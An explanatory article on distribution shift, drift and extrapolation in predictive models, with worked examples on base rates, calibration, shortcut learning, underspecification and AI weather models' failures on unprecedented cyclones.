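# Extrapolation and deployment drift: how models fail on data from later times and different populations

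## What a test score assumes, and how data can change afterwards

A predictive model is a rule that turns a description of a case into a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a tumour is malignant, whether a borrower will repay, or how much shops will sell next month. In machine learning, developers fit the rule to past cases with known answers (training), check it on other cases with known answers (testing), and then release it for use on cases whose answers are unknown. The test cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, but the cases in later use often don't. For example, a hospital may buy new laboratory equipment, a second hospital with younger patients may adopt the model, or staff may start using its scores for a decision its developers didn't have in mind. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used for training and testing and the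 data the model is later used on. Drift is distribution shift that happens over time.

A change in the data may not be visible in the model's behaviour. In *dashi*, a paper on software for studying shift in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) describe "silent failures", in which the system keeps issuing predictions without a warning although the statistical assumptions behind them no longer hold. Accuracy can drop substantially even between neighbouring places. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) reports a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% on West Virginia data and 61% on data from Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, similar people may have different job prospects in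 the two states, or Maryland may have kinds of people who hardly appear in the West Virginia data. The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### What a held-out test estimates

Seldin (2025) describes the standard setup as a protocol in the university textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A learner receives n pairs (X, Y), where X is the inputs (such as a patient's age and blood counts) and Y is the outcome. Each pair is drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, an assumption statisticians abbreviate to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". This joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome, so it covers both how often 70-year-olds with a given blood count appear and how often they are ill. The learner returns a prediction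 rule h, which is then used to predict Y for new pairs from the same distribution when only X is visible.

A loss function puts a price on each prediction. The simplest charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Users care about the expected loss,

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\big],$$

which is the average over the whole distribution, and which nobody can observe. What anyone can compute is the average loss over some finite set of cases, and it matters a great deal which set. The nearest-neighbour rule, for instance, classifies a case by copying the answer of the most similar case in its training data. On the training data themselves it makes no errors at all, because the most similar case to each one is itself. That perfect score is worthless as a forecast.

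So developers hold some cases back. In a random split, they divide one dataset by chance into a training part and a test part, fit the rule to the first and score it on the second. Because the rule does not depend on the test cases, which are draws from P(X, Y), its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of L(h). As Seldin points out, this depends on how people use the dataset, not on what they call it. If a developer scores two methods on the test set and keeps the winner, the winner's score is biased because the developer used the test set to choose it.

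The estimate is also precise, and the precision is cheap. When the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average loss on n test cases misses the expected loss by ε or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat L - L| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 test cases, the chance that the test score is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%, and with 10,000 it is negligible.

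If the cases in use come from a distribution Q(X, Y) that differs from the test distribution P, the expected loss under Q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the test score was. A larger test set drawn from P only gives a more precise estimate of the loss under P. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that repeated validation can give similar scores each time without measuring what the researchers want to know. Their main concern is whether the test data are independent of the training data. If researchers cut brain recordings from 30 people into 600 short stretches, they have 30 independent units for any claim about new people, not 600. If stretches from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, the score measures how well the model does on people already in its training data.

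A random split also treats the order of the data as meaningless. Seldin recommends shuffling unless the order carries information worth keeping, as it does with product reviews collected over time. Training on earlier reviews and testing on later ones (a time split) gives some idea of how much things vary. The choice of split can change the score substantially. In *When validation isn't enough*, Udell (2026) presented students with a model of US retail sales that explained 91% of the variation under a random split and 38% under a time split.

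Udell lists three assumptions behind ordinary validation: the order of the rows does not matter, deployment data match training data, and predictions do not affect outcomes. In Seldin's example of the third assumption failing, a forecast of congestion on a network link stops being true once operators use it to reroute traffic.

Medical researchers call it internal validation when they check a model on data from the population that supplied its training data, and external validation when they check it on people from a different location, time period or setting (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). A result's external validity is the extent to which it holds for data, people or settings other than those studied. An external test is much better evidence than an internal one about how a model will perform elsewhere,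 but it samples only one more distribution, and data from the next hospital or year may differ from both.

No procedure can guarantee performance under every possible Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, proves this with an example. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, and then the two labels are swapped while the photographs it receives stay exactly the same. A method that sees only the inputs cannot detect the swap. Any useful statement about performance after a change therefore needs an assumption about which part of P(X, Y) changed and which part stayed the same.

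### AUROC, calibration and base rate

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can stay the same while other measures of a model's performance change. The base rate (prevalence in medical papers) is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs.

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The initials stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives a model catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. That this area equals a ranking probability is not obvious. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a proof, which ends in

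$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int f_p(s)\,F_n(s)\,ds = \Pr(s_p > s_n).$$

Here f_p is the density of scores among positive cases, and F_n(s) is the share of negative cases that score below s. The integral does not depend on the base rate, so AUROC stays the same if positives become ten times rarer but the distribution of scores within each class does not change.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. The coarsest check compares the average predicted probability with the base rate. A model can rank patients well even when its probabilities are far off, as Van Calster and colleagues show with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On data from 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its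 probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a surgeon who followed the new numbers would advise women at extreme risk against the more thorough operation.

### Three kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

On the left-hand factoring, nature first picks the inputs and then the outcome given those inputs. On the right-hand one, it first picks the outcome and then the inputs that go with it. Each kind of shift corresponds to a change in one factor. With P for the training data and Q for the data in use:

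- Covariate shift: Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). The mix of inputs changes and the relation of input to outcome stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.)
- Label shift: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). Outcomes become more or less common, and cases with a given outcome look the same as before.
- Concept drift: Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). The relation of input to outcome itself changes.

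These definitions follow Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), who wanted to standardize the field's inconsistent terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found contradictory published definitions of covariate shift, most requiring P(Y | X) to stay fixed and one requiring it to change. They called label shift "prior probability shift" and concept drift "concept shift", while other writers use "concept drift" for any change at all. With older papers it is therefore safer to go by the formula than by the name. Fernández-Narro and colleagues still use the taxonomy in 2026, with medical examples: new laboratory protocols for covariate shift, the seasonal rise and fall of a disease for label shift, and a new treatment that alters how a disease progresses for concept drift.

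Which assumption is plausible depends largely on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the reverse. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems in which the inputs determine the outcome. Their example is credit-card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They limit label shift to problems in which the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. A flu epidemic, for example, makes flu more common without changing its symptoms.

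The two assumptions are not interchangeable, and Bayes' theorem shows why. In odds form,

$$\frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid X)}{P(Y{=}0 \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid Y{=}1)}{P(X \mid Y{=}0)} \times \frac{P(Y{=}1)}{P(Y{=}0)}.$$

Under label shift, the first ratio on the right stays fixed and the second changes, so the left side changes by the same factor for every input. A patient with a cough and a fever is more likely to have flu in January than in July, even though flu causes the same symptoms in both months. Label shift therefore changes P(Y | X), which stays fixed under covariate shift. (The exception is a problem in which the inputs determine the outcome with certainty, so there are no odds to adjust.) Label shift also changes P(X), because the number of people who are ill affects how common the symptoms are in the data. Since the mix of inputs changes under both kinds of shift, that change alone is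 not enough to identify which one is happening. To keep the categories separate in diagnosis-type problems, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "concept shift" only when P(X | Y) changes, meaning that a new base rate cannot explain the shift.

In their numerical example of concept drift, the inputs form two clusters on a line, one around −2 and one around 2, and at first nearly every input above zero is labelled positive. Then the relation changes so that only inputs in a band around zero are labelled positive. The clusters stay where they were, so a plot of the inputs would look the same, but a rule learned before the change would be right about half the time.

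Extrapolation is an extreme form of covariate shift, in which a model predicts for cases outside the range of conditions that the training data cover. P(X) was zero or close to it for such cases, so the training data hold little or no evidence about P(Y | X). Even if that relation has stayed the same, the model never learned it there. Udell fitted a linear model of California air quality to days with an index below 300, then applied it to dust storms in Mono County. On a day when the index reached 7,835, the model predicted 30. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the whole dataset, would not have exposed the problem, because every held-out day would also have had an index below 300.

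### Three worked examples

A hypothetical classifier labels photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious. Some moles are clear-cut and others are borderline, and the photograph shows which. The classifier is right on 95% of the clear-cut moles and 70% of the borderline ones.

*Example (a): the mix changes.* In the clinic that supplied the data, 80 moles in 100 are clear-cut. The classifier gets 76 of those right and 14 of the 20 borderline ones, for an accuracy of 90%. A referral clinic then adopts it. General practitioners send many of the easy cases home, so only 40 moles in 100 are clear-cut. The classifier gets 38 of those right and 42 of the 60 borderline ones, and its accuracy falls to 80%. This is covariate shift: the mix of photographs has changed, but the correct label for each photograph has not, and the classifier is as good as before on every one. A developer who knew the new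 mix and had recorded accuracy for each group could have predicted the 80%, but the overall figure of 90% is not enough to calculate it. Covariate shift can also raise accuracy. At a clinic where 95 moles in 100 were clear-cut, the same classifier would score nearly 94%.

*Example (b): the base rate changes.* A screening model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves alone 90% of those who do not. Its developers tested it on 1,000 people, half of them ill. It flagged 450 of the 500 ill people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 450 of its 500 alarms were correct: 90%. Now a health service uses it on the general public, where 5% have the disease. Among 1,000 people, 50 are ill and the model flags 45 of them. The other 950 are healthy and it flags 95. Of 140 alarms, 45 are correct, or about 32%. *A Priori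 Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) treats this share, the positive predictive value, as a function of sensitivity a, specificity b and base rate φ; written out, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{a\varphi}{a\varphi + (1-b)(1-\varphi)}.$$

Working in odds gives the same answer faster. When the base rate was 50%, the odds of disease after an alarm were 9:1. The odds of disease in the population have since fallen from 1:1 to 1:19, so the odds after an alarm are now 9:19, which is a probability of 9/28, or 32%.

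Two familiar scores do not reflect this change. Accuracy is still 90%, since 45 correct alarms and 855 correct all-clears make 900 in 1,000. A rule that never raised an alarm would now reach 95%. AUROC also stays the same. If the model gives only two scores, high and low, and a tie counts as half, AUROC is 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.18, which is 0.90 at any base rate. Calibration, however, gets worse. Suppose the two scores are probabilities of 90% and 10%, which were correct in the original test. In the general public, the average predicted risk is about 21%, while the actual risk is 5%.

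Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC properly measures how well scores separate the ill from the healthy at any base rate, and they reject the long-running complaint, prompted by cases like this one, that it misleads when the outcome is rare. Their arithmetic is right, but an unchanged AUROC does not show that a model's alarms are as reliable as before. They also recommend reporting a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness alongside it. The example also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, which is another form of the label-shift assumption. If the ill people in the general public have milder disease than those in the original test, sensitivity will probably drop too, and the true share of correct alarms will be below 32%.

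*Example (c): the relation changes.* Back at the first mole clinic, the mix is still 80 to 20. Dermatologists adopt new criteria for borderline moles, and the classifier, which learned the old ones, is now right on only 50% of them. Of every 100 moles, it gets 76 clear-cut and 10 borderline ones right, for an overall accuracy of 86%. The photographs look the same as before, so inspecting the inputs won't reveal the problem, and detecting it requires new diagnoses made under the new criteria. Overall accuracy falls by four points, compared with ten in example (a), but this is arguably the worse failure because the classifier now does no better than chance on the cases where a doctor would most want help.

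### Mixed changes and their pace

Real changes seldom happen one at a time. Suppose the referral clinic of example (a) also uses the new criteria of example (c). The classifier gets 38 clear-cut and 30 borderline moles right, so accuracy is 68%, a fall of 22 points. Separately, the two changes lower accuracy by 10 and 4 points. The other 8 points are lost because the new criteria make the classifier less accurate on borderline moles, which are also more common at the referral clinic.

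How much of the 22 should anyone blame on each change? *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a standard two-part split of the change in average loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[Z_0] - \mathbb{E}_P[Z_0]\big) + \mathbb{E}_Q[Z_1 - Z_0],$$

where Z₀ and Z₁ are the average loss for a given input under the old and the new relation. The first bracket changes the mix while keeping the old relation, and the last term then changes the relation under the new mix. Taking the steps in the opposite order is just as legitimate and gives different numbers. Cai and colleagues proceed differently again. They compare the old and new relations only over inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets, weighting each input by pq/(p + q), where p and q are its frequencies in the two. For the moles that gives a weight of 64% to clear-cut cases and 36% to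 borderline ones.

| Method | Points lost to the mix | Points lost to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first, then the relation | 10 | 12 |
| Change the relation first, then the mix | 18 | 4 |
| Cai and colleagues' shared weighting | 14.8 | 7.2 |

Every row adds up to 22, and all of them are correct. The share of the loss attributed to concept drift depends on the convention used, so a percentage reported in a study can only be interpreted under that study's convention. Cai and colleagues chose theirs for a practical reason, which is that nobody can compare two relations at an input that only one of the datasets contains. Averages can also hide large differences between subgroups. In example (c), the average loss of four points combines no loss for four-fifths of the moles with a loss of twenty points for the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore goes beyond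 the two-part split and searches for subgroups, above a minimum size, in which performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount.

In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought simultaneous changes in the inputs and in their relation to the outcome were rarer, and considered them impossible to solve. By 2023 Cai and colleagues assumed from the start that real shifts combine both. The later view is easier to believe, because a new hospital brings different patients along with different equipment and diagnostic habits, so there is no reason to expect only one factor of P(X, Y) to change. The problem became more tractable partly because Cai and colleagues attempted less. Their method needs enough labelled cases from the new setting to evaluate the old model there, but fewer than it would take to train a new one.

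Changes can also be sudden, gradual or seasonal. Udell tracked the error of a retail-sales forecast over time and found that it was low in calm years, spiked in the financial crisis of 2008–09, and spiked far higher in the pandemic of 2020. A single average over the whole period would have hidden both spikes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the slow wear of a traffic camera's lens as an example of gradual change. Seasonal changes recur each year. In Udell's data, December sales run about 15% above trend and February sales about 11% below it. Whether a seasonal swing counts as distribution shift depends on the training data. A model that was trained on several Decembers and receives the month as an input can learn the swing as part of P(X, Y), but for a model trained on one summer, December data is new.

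### Period, population and purpose

The three formulas describe how the distribution changes, but not why. To find the cause, it is more useful to ask whether the period, population or purpose differs between the test and the use. A difference in any of these can cause covariate shift, label shift, concept drift or a combination.

When only the period changes, the model predicts the same outcome for the same institution, but months or years later. This is drift in the strict sense, and it happens without anyone deciding on it.

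A change of population means that the model is used on different people or in different places. It can be present from the first day if the training data never resembled the intended users. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, and it would have scored well on a random split of those samples. In the clinic, it would have had to distinguish older men with the disease from older men without it.

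What users need from a model can change even when the data stay the same. Sometimes the recorded outcome was only a stand-in for what users now want to know. Reviewers of evaluation research call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the capability it is supposed to measure. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists it among the recurring concerns in 257 papers, mostly on language processing. Sometimes predictions start to drive decisions and so alter the outcomes they were about. Sometimes only the costs change. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. If those are the only costs, calling is worthwhile whenever the probability of fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. In a house worth 10 million, the threshold for the same alarm drops to about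 1 in 5,000. The inputs, the fires and the relation between them have not changed, but the owner now needs the alarm to be well calibrated between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,500. Nobody had a reason to test it in that range, because errors there never mattered to the first owner.

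## Why accurate models rely on patterns that do not last

A training procedure uses any input that helps to predict the outcome in the training data. Some inputs reflect the thing of interest, such as the biology of a tumour, while others reflect the conditions of data collection, such as a batch of chemicals that a laboratory used for one spring. A random split spreads both kinds of pattern evenly over the training and test data, so a model can score well on the test data using either.

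### Prostate cancer and ID numbers

The statistician Bradley Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, showed how much this can matter using data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. The task was to tell from gene activity which men had cancer. Efron mainly used two standard methods, random forests and boosting. A random forest grows hundreds of decision trees, each on a random resample of the training cases, and takes a majority vote. Boosting adds up many very small trees, choosing each new one to improve on the sum so far.

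Efron first split the men randomly into training and test sets of 51 each. The random forest misclassified one test man (2%) and boosting misclassified two (4%). After repeating the random split 100 times, Efron considered 3.7% a better estimate for the forest. Efron then trained both methods on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested them on the men with the highest. The forest misclassified 12 of the 51 (24%) and boosting misclassified 14. Each half still had 25 healthy men and 26 with cancer, so a change in the base rate can't explain the increase. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. With only 51 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for the forest's error rate is wide, about 13% to 37%, but even its lower end is well above the error on random splits.

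It is less certain that time was the cause. Efron conjectures that the researchers enrolled the men in the order listed and that their methods changed slightly during the study. The evidence only partly supports this, because one of the main patterns of variation in gene activity rose with ID number among the healthy men but not among the cancer patients. The experiment shows that men with low and high ID numbers differed in some way that affected the models, and that a random split hid the difference.

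The forest's accuracy did not depend on a few important genes. When Efron deleted the most useful gene and trained a new forest, it made no errors on the randomly chosen test men. He then deleted all 348 genes that the original forest had used. The replacement forest used 364 others and again made no errors. When he deleted those too, the next forest made one error. Evidently many genes were weakly related to the diagnosis, and many different combinations of them predicted it almost perfectly.

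Combining many weak predictors can produce a model that is accurate but fragile. Suppose 101 independent predictors are each right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If a change in laboratory practice lowers each predictor's accuracy to 52%, the vote is right only about 66% of the time. Genes used as predictors aren't independent, so these numbers are only an illustration, but small losses across many predictors can add up in this way.

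Efron suspects that weak predictors are also more likely to be short-lived than the few strong ones that traditional statistics looks for, and calls this "a reasonable conjecture (but no more than that)". Another example in the article fits this conjecture. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability) used 11 measurements to predict which very sick newborns would die, and its error was 20% in the first year's data and 22% in the second year's. This is weak support, because predicting newborn deaths is a different problem from the one in the gene activity example. A fair test compares different kinds of model on the same later data, as researchers did for neural architectures in 2026.

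### Genes that are informative for thirty days

Nobody knows which patterns in the prostate data were temporary, so Efron also simulated a study in which every pattern was temporary. One subject arrives each day for 400 days, alternating between a treatment group and a control group, and the study measures 200 genes in each subject. Most of the time, a gene's reading is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, each gene has one active episode, which lasts 30 days. During the episode, the gene's mean is 2 in treated subjects and −2 in controls, or the reverse, chosen at random. The model has to predict each subject's group from the gene readings.

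A random forest trained on 320 randomly chosen days and tested on the other 80 had an error of 19%. When it was trained on days 1 to 320 and tested on days 321 to 400, its error was about 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose a gene is active from day 101 to day 130, with high readings in treated subjects. A random split puts about 24 of those 30 days in the training data, which is enough for the forest to learn that a high reading on this gene means treatment. The rule is also correct on the other six or so days, which are in the test data. On a typical day about 15 of the 200 genes are active (200 × 30/400), so nearly every test day has many active genes whose link to treatment the forest has learned from neighbouring days. The forest can use these patterns without the date because an inactive gene gives a reading above 2 only about 2% of the time, so extreme readings come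 disproportionately from active genes.

In the split by date, this help is gone by day 350, because any episode under way on day 320 ends by day 349. On the remaining 51 of the 80 test days, every active gene is in an episode that began after training ended. If the gene was also active earlier, the direction of its new episode is chosen at random again, so the old rule is as likely to be wrong as right. The forest should get about half of those 51 days wrong, or roughly 25. An error of 45% on 80 days means 36 mistakes, which leaves about 10 or 11 for the first 29 days, an error rate of around 36% while the last training episodes were ending.

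The 19% is a valid measure of the error for a missing day somewhere within the 400, but the error for the days that come next is 45%. Efron writes that choosing the test set at random "is guaranteed to hide any drift effects".

The simulation is extreme because it contains no lasting patterns, while real data usually contain some. Even in the split by ID number, the prostate forest was right about three men in four, so part of what it had learned carried over.

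### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model may use a temporary pattern even when a lasting one is available. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues popularized the name "shortcut learning" for this behaviour, in which a model scores well on data like its training data by using a method its developers did not intend. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence of cancer in the training photographs, but it would be missing in a clinic where the network is supposed to help make that judgement.

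More data of the same kind would not fix this. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the model with the best possible score on a random split has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure because good test performance conflicts with the desired behaviour. Repeating the training should produce a model with the same defect.

The Google study concerns a different problem, in which there need be no conflict. A training procedure is underspecified if it can yield many models with equal test scores that behave differently in use. A toy example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the training data, and an outcome that equals both. Every rule of the form

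$$\hat y = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

is then perfect on any random split, whatever the value of w. Now suppose that x₂ comes from a sensor that breaks after release and reads zero. The prediction becomes w·x₁, which is still perfect if w = 1 and useless if w = 0. Nothing in the training or test data favoured one value over the other, so the choice depended on some incidental detail of the training procedure. Efron's forests, built on entirely separate sets of genes with nearly equal scores, were in a similar position.

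To find out whether this happens in practice, the Google researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code (D'Amour and Heller, 2021, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*). The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training images. Their accuracy on the usual test set was practically the same. The researchers then tested them on images with added defects such as motion blur and pixelation, and on some of these tests the spread in accuracy between copies was orders of magnitude larger. A developer who saw only the usual test results would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another, even though some were much worse at handling blur.

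Comparing retrained copies of a model can therefore help developers diagnose a failure. If the copies all fail in the same way on new data, the training data probably point to the wrong pattern or lack the right one, and developers need different data. If the copies disagree, some may already behave well, and a test of the required behaviour can identify them. According to D'Amour and colleagues, choosing one of these copies need not reduce accuracy on the original test.

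### What counts as extrapolation

Efron takes the simulated genes to show that prediction is easier when interpolating than when extrapolating. The two are easy to tell apart when the only variable is the day, because day 200 lies between training days and day 380 lies beyond them. It is much harder to say what "beyond" means for 6,033 genes or for the pixels of a photograph.

The usual formal answer uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training points:

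$$\mathrm{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}.$$

The convex hull of the training data is, for a single input, the range from the smallest to the largest value. For two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction is interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this definition in an appendix and noted that, under it, data with many dimensions require extrapolation even when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases.

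Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, made that consequence their main argument. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about N training points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball lies in the hull behaves as follows:

$$\Pr\big(x \in \mathrm{Hull}\big) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d,\\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d.\end{cases}$$

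The number of training points needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is already about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions, and a tiny colour image from the CIFAR benchmark has 3,072.

A new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and each added dimension creates more directions in which this can happen. With 1,000 training points and one input, the chance that a new value is neither the highest nor the lowest of the 1,001 is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. With 1,000 independent inputs, the chance of staying within the training range on all of them is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14%. The chance of lying in the hull is lower still, because the point must also stay within the training range on every weighted sum of the inputs.

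Real images behave in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes to represent each ImageNet photograph and looked at a few of them at a time. The hull of the training images contained 90% of test images when they used ten of the numbers, 26% when they used twenty, and 1% when they used thirty. Since networks classify such images very well, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull does little to predict whether a model will be accurate, and that the standard definition is a poor guide to generalization.

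Efron's prostate data support this conclusion especially clearly. The 51 training men are points in a 6,033-dimensional space, but together they span a slice of at most 50 dimensions. If the measurements contain any continuous noise, a new man's readings have zero probability of falling exactly in that slice. Every test man was therefore outside the hull in both experiments. Both splits count as extrapolation under the definition, although the error was 2% for the random split and 24% for the split by ID number.

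Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, using a second network to compress the activity in a classifier's last hidden layer to the few dimensions along which it varied. In that compressed space most test points lay inside the hull of the training points, so by the same definition the classifiers were interpolating. Whether a model interpolates therefore depends on the space in which one draws the hull. For example, a curve that winds through many dimensions has a high-dimensional hull, but straightened out it is a line. Both sides agree that, in practice, hull membership doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion.

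It is more useful to define extrapolation, as before, by the range of conditions in the training data, such as dates, storm strengths or types of camera, but this requires knowing which conditions matter. Researchers can sometimes check whether a condition matters by removing it from the training data and seeing what the model can no longer do.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

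A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything on record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans for FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere six hours at a time, using each forecast as the input for the next. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The researchers created the gray swans by deleting strong storms from this record.

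The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues deleted every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and almost all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they also trained models on the full data, on a set with a random quarter of the samples deleted but the strong storms kept, and on two sets with strong storms deleted only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of the five datasets, using different random starting values, and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

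The models trained on the full data forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their intensity. Those trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well, so a smaller training set was not itself a handicap. The models trained without strong cyclones failed. Their storms began to intensify, but the intensification slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than the cutoff, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of their forecasts began with the storm weakening, while almost all those from the full-data models reached Category 5.

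None of the retrained copies got it right. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. Choosing a different random seed would not have helped, as it would have with the blurred photographs.

The usual scores did not reveal the problem. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds are not rare.

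Some knowledge transferred between oceans. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted intensification for every test storm there, often to well below 970 hectopascals, and models trained without strong North Atlantic storms did the same in the Atlantic. They were still less accurate overall than the full-data models, though in the Western Pacific they roughly matched them on 3 of 13 storms. This transfer was not guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly encode global location.

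Winter storms outside the tropics did not help, although the researchers had left them in the training data and their central pressure often falls below 988 hPa. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive these storms, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Checking the range of pressures in the training data would therefore not have revealed that it lacked strong tropical cyclones.

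The study tested one model, FourCastNet, on one kind of extreme weather. The researchers chose this early model partly because newer ones cost much more to train. They expected other AI weather models to have the same limit, but had not tested any.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

In October 2026, the same group examined how newer models forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*). The storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, where the training data had never exceeded 33. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Sun and colleagues distinguish two explanations. The models could have learned from weaker storms in the same place, which they call extrapolation, or from equally strong storms of the same type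 elsewhere, which they call translocation. Many such strong storms had occurred in the Northern Hemisphere.

To decide between the two, they continued GraphCast's training on altered data. They capped rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres and left the Dubai records unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimetres, while the forecast of winds and pressure remained good. This is strong evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment was that the model can't extrapolate, because the cap both removed strong examples and added false ones, in which powerful storms bring only moderate rain.

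Sun and colleagues also speculate that storms from distant regions may lie close together in the model's internal representation. If so, translocation between regions would be interpolation within that representation, as Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed spaces would suggest.

Other researchers have studied forecasts of record-breaking weather without retraining any models, and their results seem to conflict. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the leading European physics-based model beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other AI models on such events. The AI models underestimated how extreme the events were, especially when they broke the record by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that AI models can't extrapolate.

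Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues object in *Beyond the record* (2026) that such a pattern can arise without any failure to extrapolate. Suppose the best available information makes tomorrow's high equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees. A model that gives a single number and minimizes average squared error should predict 40. If researchers then examine only the days that broke a record of 41, all of those days reached 42, so the forecast looks two degrees too low each time. Picking more extreme days makes the apparent bias larger.

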